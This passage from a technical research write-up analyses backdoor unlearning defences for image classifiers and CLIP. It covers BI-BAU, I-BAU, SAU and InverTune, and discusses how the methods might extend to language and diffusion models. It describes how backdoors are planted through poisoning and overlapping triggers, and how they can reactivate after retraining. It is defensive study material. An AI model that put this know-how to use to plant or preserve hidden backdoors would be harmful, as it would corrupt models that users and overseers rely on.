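g(x_u) is parallel to θ_B − θ_C, and

g(x_u) is perpendicular to θ_C − θ₀.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, which start at (0, 0). Clean training moves them to (1, 0), and the backdoor then moves them to (1, 1). The model's output is the dot product of the weights with the input's gradient.

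| Input | Gradient | Output of clean model | Output of backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Triggered picture | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Artificial example | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The backdoor's weight change is (0, 1). It leaves the clean picture's output at 1 and raises the triggered picture's output from 1 to 2.

Suppose the defender trains only on the triggered picture, with the correct value 1 as its label. Each step adds a multiple of (1, 1), so both weights fall together until they reach (0.5, 0.5). The output on the triggered picture is now correct, but the output on the clean picture has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Because the triggered picture still contains ordinary image content, unlearning on it also degrades part of the clean task.

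If the defender trains on both pictures with the value 1, the only solution is (1, 0), the clean model. The artificial example alone can also recover the clean model. Its gradient meets both conditions of Proposition 1, and training the model to output 0 on it, as the clean model does, lowers the second weight to 0 without changing the first.

### Where the proof falls short

The example shows that the two conditions are not necessary for complete unlearning, although Zhu and colleagues present them as necessary. Training on the clean and triggered pictures together restores the clean model, even though neither picture's gradient is parallel to (0, 1) or perpendicular to (1, 0).

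The proof starts from correct equations. Let θ_U be the weights after unlearning, and assume, as the paper does, that the backdoor did not change the outputs on clean inputs. Complete unlearning then requires

g(x) · (θ_U − θ_B) = 0 for every clean input x, and

g(x′) · (θ_U − θ_B) = −g(x′) · (θ_B − θ_C) for every triggered input x′.

Both equations constrain the total weight change. The proof then treats that total as the gradient direction of the unlearning task and applies the result to each example separately. This is valid for a single example, but several examples can each push the weights in the wrong direction and still add up to a change in the right one.

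The paper also concludes from the equation for triggered inputs that the unlearning must exactly reverse the backdoor's weight change. That follows only if the gradients of the triggered inputs cover every direction in which the weights can move. In the small model, the weights (0.5, 0.5) satisfy this equation but are not the clean weights.

The conditions are sufficient to recover the clean weights if each label equals the clean model's output. When every gradient is parallel to the backdoor's weight change, training can only move the weights along that line, and with these labels it stops at the clean weights. Wrong labels would make training stop too early or overshoot.

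The two conditions can also contradict each other. If the backdoor's weight change overlaps with the change from clean training, no gradient can be parallel to the first and perpendicular to the second. Complete unlearning is still possible, because exactly reversing the backdoor's change restores the clean model whatever the angle between the tasks. Orthogonality matters because defenders are imprecise. Moving the weights somewhat too far along the backdoor's line reduces accuracy on the clean task if the tasks overlap, but does no harm to it if they are perpendicular.

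### Proposition 2 and an apparent contradiction

Proposition 2 applies the principle to images. The defender searches for x̃, a slightly altered copy of a clean image x. For x̃ to be useful, the backdoored model should classify it as the attacker's class y* and the clean model should classify it as the image's true class y.

The condition on the clean model excludes alterations that change what the picture shows. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, point out that without such a condition, replacing a picture with a genuine one of the target class would count as a trigger, and every clean model would count as backdoored. Unlearning needs the condition too, because if the search turned a cat into a convincing aeroplane, training the model to call the result a cat would teach it a mistake.

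Taken literally, however, the two propositions conflict. If g(x_u) is perpendicular to θ_C − θ₀, the linear formula gives

f(x_u; θ_C) = f(x_u; θ₀) + g(x_u) · (θ_C − θ₀) = f(x_u; θ₀)

so clean training has not changed the output on that example at all. The clean model's answer is whatever the untrained network happened to produce, and it could match the true class only by luck.

The table shows the same problem. Proposition 1 selects the artificial example, but the clean model outputs 0 on it, whereas it outputs 1 on a picture. A defender who labelled this example 1, as if it were an ordinary picture, would achieve nothing, because the backdoored model already outputs 1. Proposition 2 selects the triggered picture, on which the clean model outputs 1 and the backdoored model outputs 2, but its gradient is 45 degrees away from the backdoor's weight change. The paper's proof of Proposition 2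 ignores this difference. It assumes that the unlearning gradients are parallel to those of triggered inputs, whereas Proposition 1 makes them parallel to the weight change.

In practice, BI-BAU compares an altered picture with its original, which removes most of the conflict. The triggered picture's gradient minus the clean picture's is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), which equals the backdoor's weight change. An altered picture can therefore satisfy Proposition 2 while the difference between its gradient and the original's satisfies Proposition 1. These differences are easy to compute in a classifier's last layer, because the gradient of a class score with respect to that class's weights is the picture's list of features, z(x).

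As well as choosing examples by their differences, the defender needs to train on the originals, because training on x̃ alone uses its whole gradient, including the part it shares with the original. Training on both cancels that part. In the small model, the successful repair with two pictures subtracts (1, 1) once and adds (1, 0) once, for a total change of (0, −1). The principle therefore applies to pairs in which the altered picture differs from its original as the trigger would make it differ, and the defender should train on both pictures with the true label.

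### How orthogonal real backdoors are

Theorists often assume that the trigger is orthogonal, or nearly orthogonal, to the signal of the clean task. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives some of its results under this assumption. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) plants a backdoor with a single poisoned example placed along one chosen direction, and proves that the attack has limited effect on the clean task.

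Zhang and colleagues measured the angle in trained networks between the average gradient of the loss over a batch of clean pictures and the average gradient over a batch of triggered ones. They also measured linearity, which is how closely the response of the neurons that carry the backdoor follows a straight line under small disturbances, on a scale up to 1. The table lists their results for some of the 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, with the ASR that remained after two unlearning defences, NAD and SEAM.

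| Attack and trigger | Angle | Linearity | ASR after NAD | ASR after SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, a patch | 79° | 0.99 | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Lira, faint generated noise | 73° | 1.00 | 100% | 2.0% |
| SIG, faint stripes | 72° | 0.77 | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| WaNet, a slight warp | 65° | 0.82 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Reflection, an artificial reflection | 61° | 0.88 | 99.0% | 27.0% |
| Composite, a combination of ordinary features | 43° | 0.68 | 93.9% | 52.4% |

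They follow earlier work in counting about 70° as orthogonal, which is generous. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, and two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions would almost always be within a tenth of a degree of 90°. Even the *BadNets* gradients overlap with the clean ones far more than they would by chance.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences are weakest against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. Reflection and Composite fit this conclusion well, but WaNet and Lira do not. Both defences easily removed WaNet despite its smaller angle, and Lira survived NAD despite high scores on both measures.

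Their controlled experiments are better evidence. When they trained a patch trigger to work only on pictures from one class, the angle fell from about 79° to 47–50°, while linearity stayed at 0.95 or above. After NAD, the ASR was 12–43%, compared with 1–2% for ordinary patch triggers. A trigger that depends on what the picture shows has to share features with the clean task, which makes it harder to remove on its own.

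### Two earlier defences

BI-BAU builds on two earlier methods of adversarial unlearning. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, introduced I-BAU, which looks for a single alteration δ that raises the loss on all the clean pictures at once, as a patch would:

min over θ of max over δ of the average loss on (x + δ, y), with the size of δ limited

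Simply alternating between searching for δ and updating the weights gave erratic results, because each update relied on the search finding the worst possible δ, which it rarely did. I-BAU therefore corrects the gradient with an estimate of how δ would shift as the weights change. In the original tests, the method still worked with only 100 clean images.

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) searches for a separate alteration for each picture. Many such alterations exploit ordinary weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, and training against all of them lowers accuracy. SAU concentrates on those that make the original backdoored model and the partly repaired model predict the *same* wrong class. These must include any real trigger that still works, provided it is within the permitted size. SAU failed to remove a warp trigger that exceeded that size on Tiny ImageNet,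 a set of small pictures in 200 classes.

SAU's training loss lowers the probability of the backdoored model's wrong answer but does not determine which class replaces it, so the trigger can shift predictions to another wrong class. On CIFAR-10, SAU reduced the ASR of the stripe trigger to 1.7%, but the repaired model classified only 58% of striped pictures correctly, compared with 89% of clean ones. Stripes may also make some pictures harder to recognise, so this shift may not account for the whole gap.

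### How BI-BAU searches for examples

Because the clean model in Proposition 2 is unknown, Zhu and colleagues describe the task as blind inversion, which means recovering an unknown input (the altered picture) through an unknown process (the clean model). Their method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), uses the model under repair in place of the clean one. It alternates between searching for altered pictures with the weights fixed and updating the weights on those pictures. The paper derives this from expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternately estimates hidden data and unknown parameters. Expectation-maximisation works with a whole probability distribution over the hidden data, whereas BI-BAU finds altered pictures by gradient search, so the usual guarantee of steady improvement under expectation-maximisation does not apply to BI-BAU.

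The search makes 20 small steps for each picture and may change each pixel by at most 25 of its 255 brightness levels. It therefore cannot draw a white square on a dark background, but it may find a fainter pattern that has a similar effect on the features. With B for the original backdoored model and U for the model under repair, it maximises

−CE(B(x̃), y*) − L_kd + L_prior

CE is the cross-entropy loss, so the first term makes B assign the picture to the attacker's class.

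L_kd preserves the picture's meaning. It is

0.2 · KL(U(x̃) ‖ B(x)) + 0.8 · CE(U(x̃), y)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities that U gives the altered picture and those that B gives the original. Subtracting L_kd favours pictures that U still classifies correctly. SAU prefers the reverse, pictures that mislead both models.

L_prior carries the alignment principle:

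(z(x̃) − z(x)) · (w_B − w_U) − cos(β + k · 90°)

Here w_B and w_U are the last-layer weights of the two models, and w_B − w_U stands in for the backdoor's weight change. The product is large when the alteration moves the features in that direction. The last layer has one list of weights per class, and the formula doesn't specify which to use. The cosine term controls β, the angle between the change in features and the original features. The term is greatest when β = 180° − k · 90°, which is 90° for k = 1, 108° for k = 0.8 and 162° for k = 0.2. At angles well above 90°, the alteration cancels part of the picture's own features, so a low k attacks the backdoor more strongly but loses some of the clean content.

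At the start of the repair, U and B are the same model. The search then requires one model to assign the same picture to two classes, and w_B − w_U is zero, so it gives no direction. The terms become informative only after the first updates change U. From then on, w_B − w_U reflects whatever the repair has changed so far, whether or not that was the backdoor.

### How BI-BAU updates the weights

BI-BAU then trains U on the clean pictures and their altered copies, all with the true labels. As the small model showed, this pairing is what keeps the clean task intact. Two further terms depend on how far the weights have moved from θ_B:

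γ₁ / (1 + D_altered) + γ₂ · D_clean

Each D is a squared distance between θ and θ_B that counts a weight more heavily the more predictions depend on it. D_clean uses the predictions on clean pictures, so its term discourages changes to weights that matter for the clean task. This is elastic weight consolidation, a standard remedy for forgetting in continual learning. D_altered uses the predictions on altered pictures and appears in a denominator, so its term encourages changes to weights that matter for the backdoor. Because the distance is squared, this term encourages movement in either direction, so in the two-weight model it would favour (1, 2), a stronger backdoor, as much as (1, 0). Only the true labels on the altered pictures make the repair move the weights in the right direction.

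A defender who doesn't know the attacker's class can replace −CE(B(x̃), y*) with +CE(B(x̃), y), so that the search accepts any wrong class. This search probably ends up in the attacker's class much of the time, because a backdoor is often the easiest way to cause a misclassification. It also avoids the separate search for each class that made Neural Cleanse slow. Twenty epochs of BI-BAU on a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, took 418 seconds, compared with 308 for ordinary training.

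### Results on image classifiers

Zhu and colleagues gave each defence 5% of the clean training data and tested it on ResNet-18 models with eight different backdoors. The table shows average results on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 89.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 28.1% | 89.2% |
| I-BAU | 33.8% | 86.8% |
| SAU | 10.0% | 83.8% |
| BI-BAU, target class known | 4.8% | 85.6% |
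| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 1.41% | 85.6% |

The version without knowledge of the target class did best, but it lowered clean accuracy by 4.31 points. The drop varied by attack, from about 2 points for the *BadNets* patch to more than 10 for SIG. SIG's poisoned pictures all keep their correct labels, so the model learns the stripes as another feature of a real class. I-BAU left SIG's ASR at 94%.

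BI-BAU also resists reactivation almost as well on average as unlearning with the real trigger, with an ASR after retraining of 12.48% against 10.04%. The averages are close mainly because unlearning with the real trigger did badly on the reflection attack, where BI-BAU kept the ASR after retraining to 11.6%. Over the other nine attacks, the ASR averages 12.6% for BI-BAU and 3.3% for the real trigger, so knowing the trigger is still a considerable advantage.

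On Tiny ImageNet, the version for an unknown target class was less resistant to retraining, which brought the ASR back to 32% on average and to 97% for SIG. The version for a known target class averaged 14%. With 200 classes, the search can find many more wrong answers, so it may be less likely to find the backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches and has the same basic design as a language model. They took the image half of CLIP, added a classification layer, and planted backdoors by fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Knowing the target class helped on this network. With that knowledge, the average ASR was 2.9% and clean accuracy fell by 5.7 points. Without it, the ASR was 5.4% and accuracy fell by 8.1 points. Retraining raised the average ASR to between 18% and 19% in both versions. Some backdoors recovered more than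 the average, and even the simple *BadNets* backdoor returned to 55% when the target class was unknown. The paper reports no other defence on this network, so its results don't show whether BI-BAU keeps its lead there.

The results look better than a defender could expect, for two reasons. First, Zhu and colleagues chose some settings according to the attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do. They set k to 0.8 in general, but to 0.4 for the reflection trigger and 0.2 for four other difficult attacks. For all five, they also raised the learning rate and weakened the protection of the clean task. Second, they don't report the share of triggered pictures that the repaired models classify correctly, so the low ASR could hide some trigger shifting.

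### Which parts of the method matter

Zhu and colleagues tested what the extra terms contribute by removing them in two groups. One group protects the clean task (L_kd and the penalty on D_clean), and the other targets the backdoor (L_prior and the reward for D_altered). The figures are averages over four attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 5.3% | 65.7% |
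| With the terms that protect the clean task | 87.1% | 10.2% | 74.6% |
| With the terms that target the backdoor | 80.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| With both (BI-BAU) | 84.2% | 1.6% | 5.5% |

Plain adversarial training already achieves a low ASR, but most of the backdoor returns after retraining. The terms that target the backdoor account for nearly all of the improvement but reduce accuracy, and the protective terms recover about 3 points of that loss.

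This supports the general approach more than it supports alignment. L_prior selects pictures whose features move in the backdoor's direction, while the reward for D_altered pushes the weights away from their backdoored values. The experiment always adds or removes both terms together. Min and colleagues had already found that practical defences fail under retraining because they leave the weights too close to the backdoored ones, so the reward for distance might explain much of the gain without any alignment of features. Testing each term alone would settle this.

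### When backdoor and clean features overlap

An attacker who knows how BI-BAU works can try to make the two tasks inseparable. Zhu and colleagues simulated this with two attacks that already blur the distinction by leaving the correct label on some triggered pictures. During the poisoned training, they added a loss term that pulls the features of triggered pictures towards those of genuine pictures from the target class.

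BI-BAU still removed these backdoors, with an average ASR of 6.0% after the repair and 7.7% after retraining. But clean accuracy fell from 92.36% to 74.75%. Because the features overlap, updates that weaken the backdoor also weaken the recognition of ordinary pictures. Zhu and colleagues accept this loss because they prioritise thorough removal, and they acknowledge that a still stronger overlap might defeat the method. An attacker can therefore do damage even if the defender removes the backdoor, because removing it makes the classifier much less accurate.

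## Which steps depend on the model being a classifier

BI-BAU is a defence for image models, and Zhu and colleagues leave language and diffusion models to future work. They call the framework extensible in theory, but warn that adapting the principle "may depend on the model architecture and task specifics". They do not list the specifics, but their derivation relies on six:

- a true label for each example
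- a short list of possible targets
- inputs that can change in small continuous steps
- a final linear layer whose features stand in for gradients
- one output per input
- training that stays close to linear

Language and diffusion models have some of the six properties. For example, a language model also ends in a linear layer, and a diffusion model starts from noise, which is continuous like an image.

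### A true label for each example

BI-BAU uses a picture's true class in both its search and its weight updates. If the defender doesn't know the attacker's target class, the search accepts any class other than the true one. A picture needs no new label after its pixels are slightly altered, because its true class stays the same.

A prompt to a language model has no such label, though training can still use the backdoored model's own responses to the prompt without its trigger. Searching for a change to the prompt that produces "any other answer" does not work, because a different response is often correct for the changed prompt, whereas every other class is a mistake for a classifier. For example, a search that lowers the probability of "Paris" as the answer to a question about the capital of France could succeed by changing France to Spain.

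Correct training labels are easier to get for diffusion models, because the label is the noise that the defender adds to the picture. The defender can insert a suspected trigger phrase into the picture's caption and still know the correct prediction. Noise triggers are harder, because the picture and its caption don't determine the correct prediction when the input contains an offset as well as random noise. The correct prediction might be the random noise alone, which would leave the offset in the finished image, or the noise and the offset together, which would remove both.

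### A short list of possible targets

A defender who suspects a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier can search for a trigger ten times, once per class. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible target strings of just five tokens is

128,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵

At Neural Cleanse's 14.6 seconds per search, trying every five-token string would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ years, a billion times the age of the universe. That count leaves out longer strings and backdoors with no fixed string, such as one that switches the response to French. There are even more possible images, since a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three colours, can take 256³⁰⁷² forms, or about 10⁷³⁹⁸.

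A defender could narrow the search. Language models write one token at a time, so the defender could look for inputs that force a particular first token. That would take 128,000 searches, or 22 days at the same rate. But a first token such as "MY" also begins many innocent sentences, so finding a prompt that produces it is weak evidence of a backdoor. The defender could also search for a kind of response, such as French text or insecure code, and use a second model to score the output. This covers any number of strings at once, but only the kinds of misbehaviour the defender has thought of.

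### Inputs that change in small steps

BI-BAU's search adjusts the brightness of pixels in small steps. Tokens don't allow this, since there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "car".

The usual workaround is to search over embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts its tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so a gradient search can adjust them gradually. The result will normally lie between the embeddings of real tokens, so nobody could type it. That may be acceptable for unlearning, since Neural Cleanse removed real triggers using patches that looked nothing like them. Limiting the size of the change is a bigger problem. A cat in an image remains recognisable when no pixel changes by more than 25 brightness levels, but no similar limit on how far embeddings move guarantees that a sentence keeps its meaning.

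In a diffusion model, the defender can adjust the starting noise directly, but calculating the effect on the finished image takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 denoising steps, a 20-step search like BI-BAU's needs 20,000 evaluations of the network for one image, and the gradient has to pass back through all of them. Searching for noise that changes a single prediction takes much less computation, but the change may have little effect on the image because later steps can correct it. If the trigger is in the prompt, the defender faces the same problem with tokens as in a language model.

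### A final linear layer

BI-BAU replaces the full gradients in Proposition 1 with a picture's features, which are the gradients for a classifier's last layer. The same substitution is possible in a language model. The score of token v at position t is w_v · hₜ, where w_v is the token's weight vector and hₜ is the model's internal representation at that position, so the gradient of the score with respect to w_v is hₜ. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) uses internal representations in place of gradients in this way to analyse which token positions matter for fine-tuning.

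BI-BAU uses the difference between the last layers of the backdoored model and the model under repair as the backdoor's direction, but in a language model this difference may contain little information about the backdoor. Many developers fine-tune language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to selected layers, often only those in the attention mechanism. If the defender repairs the model this way, the two last layers stay identical and the difference is zero. If the attacker used LoRA this way and the defender trains every layer, the difference reflects only the repair, because the backdoor never changed the last layer.

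A diffusion network usually ends in a linear operation too, but its outputs are noise values for each pixel. No set of weights in that layer corresponds to the attacker's image the way a set of weights in a classifier's final layer corresponds to a class.

The direct replacement is the full gradient. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it contains 8 billion numbers per example, or 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. Measuring how the trigger changes the activations in a middle layer would take less storage, but the defender would first need the trigger or a good approximation of it.

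### One output per input

The definition of complete unlearning compares one list of class scores per input. A language model produces a list of scores at every position, and each list depends on the earlier tokens. The model therefore has a separate gradient for each position as well as for each text, and the alignment condition does not specify which ones to use.

Kowsher and Chen argue that in models that read from left to right, later positions carry at least as much training signal as earlier ones, because they have access to more of the text. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B while sending gradients through only the last positions of each sequence. On six sets of arithmetic problems, average accuracy was 83.4% with the last 300 positions, 82.9% with all positions and 39.9% with the last ten. A defender may therefore be able to ignore many positions. But these were ordinary tasks, and a backdoor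 could depend mainly on the position where the response first differs from the clean one.

They also found that, at any one position, the gradients of different texts were concentrated in a few shared directions. The effective number of directions (the total strength divided by the strength of the strongest direction) was between 1.5 and 5.2 in all three models they measured. If unrelated texts have such similar gradients, clean and triggered texts probably do too, and updates on triggered texts would then disturb the clean task. Working with the difference between a triggered text and its clean original is therefore more important, because most of the shared part should cancel.

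A diffusion model makes a prediction at every denoising step, and each prediction changes the input to the next step. The trigger may matter more at some steps than at others. Ordinary training chooses steps at random, so a defender who does the same might train mostly on steps where the backdoor has little effect.

### Training that stays close to linear

The derivation assumes that each input's gradient stays the same from the start of clean training to the end of unlearning. This is implausible for a language model that starts from random weights, since pretraining changes nearly everything about it. It would be fairer to let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and ask whether the assumption holds from that point on.

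*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* relies on a related separation between tasks in the weights of CLIP. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) provided early evidence for language models, using 14 language-understanding tasks. Fine-tuning often behaved almost linearly when the input included a meaningful prompt, such as a phrase that turns a classification task into filling in a missing word, but some tasks did not show this behaviour. All the experiments used one model, which fills gaps in text, and only a few training examples per task.

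Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) measured the gap directly in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter text classifier, with LoRA and compared its predictions with those of a linear approximation trained on the same task. They also added a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained weights, which should keep the model where the approximation is good. The table shows some of the results for two tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is positive. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions.

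| Task | Penalty λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Divergence from linear model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 50 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 74.6% |
| Grammar | 10 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| Grammar | 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| Film reviews | 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |
| Film reviews | 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% |
| Film reviews | 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4% |
| Film reviews | 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |

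A stronger penalty generally brings the model closer to its linear approximation, though on film reviews the model with no penalty was slightly closer than the one with a weak penalty. A moderate penalty reduces accuracy only slightly. The remaining gap between the model and its approximation is still large. With two classes, a divergence of 0.54 is roughly the difference between a prediction of 96% and one of 50%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap, but that limit grows with the length of training.

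The newest evidence comes from LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model that generates text. When Kowsher and Chen fine-tuned it, the average weight change stayed below 0.011 in every parameter group, which they take as support for the linear picture. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of outputs, because small changes to billions of weights can add up to a large, non-linear change in what the model writes. Kowsher and Chen describe their theory as a guide to design rather than an exact account of fine-tuning.

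So linearity is at best a rough guide for backdoors planted by fine-tuning, and these experiments provide no evidence about backdoors planted in pretraining. The penalty that makes fine-tuning more linear also works against a defender, because it would keep the repaired model close to the backdoored one, where the backdoor is easy to reactivate.

The model doesn't need to be globally linear if the defender recomputes the gradients during training, since any model is nearly linear over a small enough step. The goal of reversing the backdoor's weight change doesn't depend on linearity either, because a model with the clean weights behaves like the clean model whatever path training takes to reach them.

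### CLIP as an intermediate case

CLIP lies between a classifier and a generator. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of features, and a second network does the same for a text. The model scores how well they match by the cosine of the angle between the two lists. To classify a picture, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the best match. The user can choose any phrases, so CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It still resembles an image classifier in that its image input is continuous and it gives a single score for each pair of picture and text.

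Zhu and colleagues adapt BI-BAU to CLIP by replacing the parts that need classes. In place of cross-entropy they use CLIP's own training loss, which for a picture I and its caption T is

−log [ exp(cos(I, T) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(I, Tₖ) / τ) ]

Here cos(I, T) is the cosine similarity between the features of picture I and caption T, τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones, and the sum runs over all the captions in the current batch. The full loss averages this with the same formula applied in the other direction, from caption to picture. The batch's captions thus act as a temporary list of classes. To preserve a picture's meaning, the search is designed to keep its pattern of similarities to these captions unchanged.

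The alignment term loses more when adapted to CLIP. CLIP has no class weights from which to estimate the backdoor's direction, so the new term rewards a large squared distance between the features of the altered picture and the original, whatever the direction of the change. The term that controls the angle to the picture's original features remains, but no part of the formula specifies the backdoor's direction.

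The printed search objective also seems to contain an error. It lowers the contrastive loss between an altered picture and its own caption, which would make the two match better. To find something that acts like a trigger, the search would have to raise that loss or use captions of the attacker's target.

Zhu and colleagues planted two backdoors in CLIP, the *BadNets* patch and BadCLIP, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. They then repaired the model with 50,000 pairs of pictures and captions, updating only the image encoder. CleanCLIP, an earlier defence for this kind of model, left BadCLIP with an ASR of 92.1%. It reduced the *BadNets* backdoor, but retraining on a few poisoned examples brought the ASR back to 42.7%. BI-BAU kept the ASR low for both attacks, before and after retraining, with a small loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that adversarial unlearning can work without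 a class list, but it hardly tests the alignment principle, because the method used here no longer includes the term that expressed it. The test also covers only triggers in pictures, and a repair that leaves the text encoder unchanged cannot remove a backdoor from it.

*InverTune*, a defence that Sun, Li and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2026, instead identifies the target first. It searches for a single faint pattern that makes CLIP mismatch as many pictures as possible, without specifying what they should match instead. In a backdoored model, the attacker's target is the easiest wrong answer to reach, so the pattern tends to produce that answer. The defender compares how often the model chooses each label with and without the pattern, and takes the label with the largest increase as the target.

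The attacker's target in these tests was "mushroom". With BadCLIP, the model labeled 6 of 50,000 pictures "mushroom" before the pattern was added and 48,623 after, an increase of 97.2 percentage points. The next largest increase was 2.1 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. Other attacks gave a weaker signal. For WaNet, the warp trigger, the two labels nearly tied at 26.4 and 26.0 points. When the attacker poisoned only 0.01% of the data, the method could not identify the target, but the attack worked on just 1.3% of pictures.

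Once the target is known, Sun and colleagues reconstruct a patch that makes the model match pictures to the target's text, much as Neural Cleanse does for a class. They then find the neurons that respond most to the patch and fine-tune only those to behave the same with and without it. This reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 98.4% to 0.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. In a second test, where the model had to find captions for pictures, the share of triggered pictures that had mushroom captions among the top ten fell from 99.3% to 0.7%.

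The repair depends on finding roughly the right target. The researchers gave the method wrong labels on purpose and measured how much of the BadCLIP backdoor remained:

| Target that the defender assumes | ASR after repair |
|---|---|
| Mushroom (correct) | 0.5% |
| Agaric | 1.0% |
| Maillot, a swimsuit | 49.4% |
| Cardigan | 57.6% |
| Bee | 78.9% |

This matters because InverTune avoids a separate search for every possible target but still identifies the target by choosing from a list of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Sun and colleagues argue that a target outside the list will usually have a close relative on it, as agaric is to mushroom. That is reasonable for objects, but less so for a target such as a person's name or a political slogan. A generative model might be easier in this respect, because if a defender found a disturbance that set off the backdoor in a language model, the model would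 write out the target itself.

The faint pattern is much better at revealing the target than at removing the backdoor. Sun and colleagues' proof that it is functionally equivalent to the trigger assumes that the trigger shifts every picture's features by about the same amount in the same direction. When they fine-tuned on this pattern instead of the reconstructed patch, BadCLIP's ASR was still 54.3%. When they altered each picture separately, aiming for "mushroom", it was 33.4%. BI-BAU also alters each picture separately and had more success with BadCLIP, perhaps because it retrains the whole image encoder on 50,000 pairs, whereas InverTune adjusts selected neurons with a batch of 64 pictures. Sun and colleagues did not test whether retraining brings the backdoor back, so more of it may remain than the low ASRs indicate.

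Their search for the affected neurons is also relevant to BI-BAU's use of the last layer. In a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the reconstructed BadCLIP patch changed the average activations of the last stage by 138% of their normal size, and those of earlier stages by at most 18%. In a transformer version, the largest changes were in the fourth and fifth of twelve blocks, at 38% and 36%, while the last block changed by only 14%. Language models are also transformers, so if their backdoors follow the same pattern, a method that uses only the final features could miss the layers where the trigger has the most effect.

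### Complete unlearning as a training objective

Zhu and colleagues state their two conditions for complete unlearning only for classifiers. The conditions require the repaired model U to match the clean model C on both clean and triggered inputs. The two objectives below adapt these conditions to generative models, and do not come from Zhu and colleagues' paper or from a tested method.

For a language model, let sₜ be a clean prompt followed by the first t − 1 tokens of a response, and let s′ₜ be the same for a triggered prompt. C(sₜ) and U(sₜ) are the two models' probabilities for the next token. The objective is to minimise

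Σₜ KL( C(sₜ) ‖ U(sₜ) ) + Σₜ KL( C(s′ₜ) ‖ U(s′ₜ) )

averaged over prompts and over responses that C writes. Each sum then equals the divergence between the models' probabilities for whole responses, so it is zero only if U is as likely as C to give any particular response.

The defender does not have C, and the formula does not provide a substitute. The formula also does not specify which model's responses to train on. If they all come from a clean model, U is never trained to recover from a response that has already started to go wrong, for example by switching to French. If they come from U, the sums no longer equal the divergence between whole responses.

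The order of the two models inside the divergence also matters. Suppose U writes the attacker's sentence on 1% of triggered prompts and otherwise responds exactly as C would. The second sum is then −log 0.99, or about 0.01, which only weakly pushes training to remove the remaining 1%. With the models swapped and the responses drawn from U, the sum is about 0.4 if C's probability of writing that sentence is 10⁻²⁰. The swapped version penalises leftover bad behaviour more, but it penalises the loss of some good responses less.

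For a diffusion model, let U(xₜ, t, c) be the noise that the repaired model predicts for the noisy image xₜ at step t with prompt c. The corresponding objective is

Σₜ ‖ U(xₜ, t, c) − C(xₜ, t, c) ‖² + Σₜ ‖ U(x′ₜ, t, c′) − C(x′ₜ, t, c′) ‖²

again averaged over examples. For a prompt trigger, c′ contains the trigger and x′ₜ is an ordinary noisy image. For a noise trigger, the prompt is unchanged and x′ₜ carries the offset. The two objectives are close relatives. In the standard model, each denoising step draws from a normal distribution centred on a value that the predicted noise determines. If both models use the same spread, the divergence between their steps is the squared difference in predicted noise times a factor that depends on t.

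Ordinary diffusion training drops that factor, and it is unclear whether unlearning should too. The choice determines whether the repair concentrates on the early steps, which settle the layout of the image, or on the later ones, which add detail. The objective also leaves the source of the noisy images unspecified. The defender can add noise to real pictures, but a backdoored model that starts from triggered noise may pass through images that look nothing like those noised pictures. For a noise trigger, the defender must also decide how much of the offset should remain at each step.

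Both objectives describe the model the defender wants, but neither includes the alignment principle, which concerns the direction of the updates that produce that model. Pairing each triggered input with its clean original would help here too. However, both formulas assume that the defender already has triggered inputs, and a defender who has only downloaded a model must first find the trigger or something with the same effect.

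## Finding a language model's trigger or a perturbation that imitates it

In a classifier, an optimiser can build a substitute for the trigger pixel by pixel, one class at a time. For language models, researchers have tried to recover the trigger's text, to recover the attacker's target output, or to find a perturbation of the internal activations that has the trigger's effect. Proposition 2 applies in every case, so what the search finds should make the backdoored model misbehave while a clean model behaves normally. If a clean model misbehaves too, the defender has found an ordinary weakness, and training against it may leave the backdoor in place.

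### Why text resists trigger inversion

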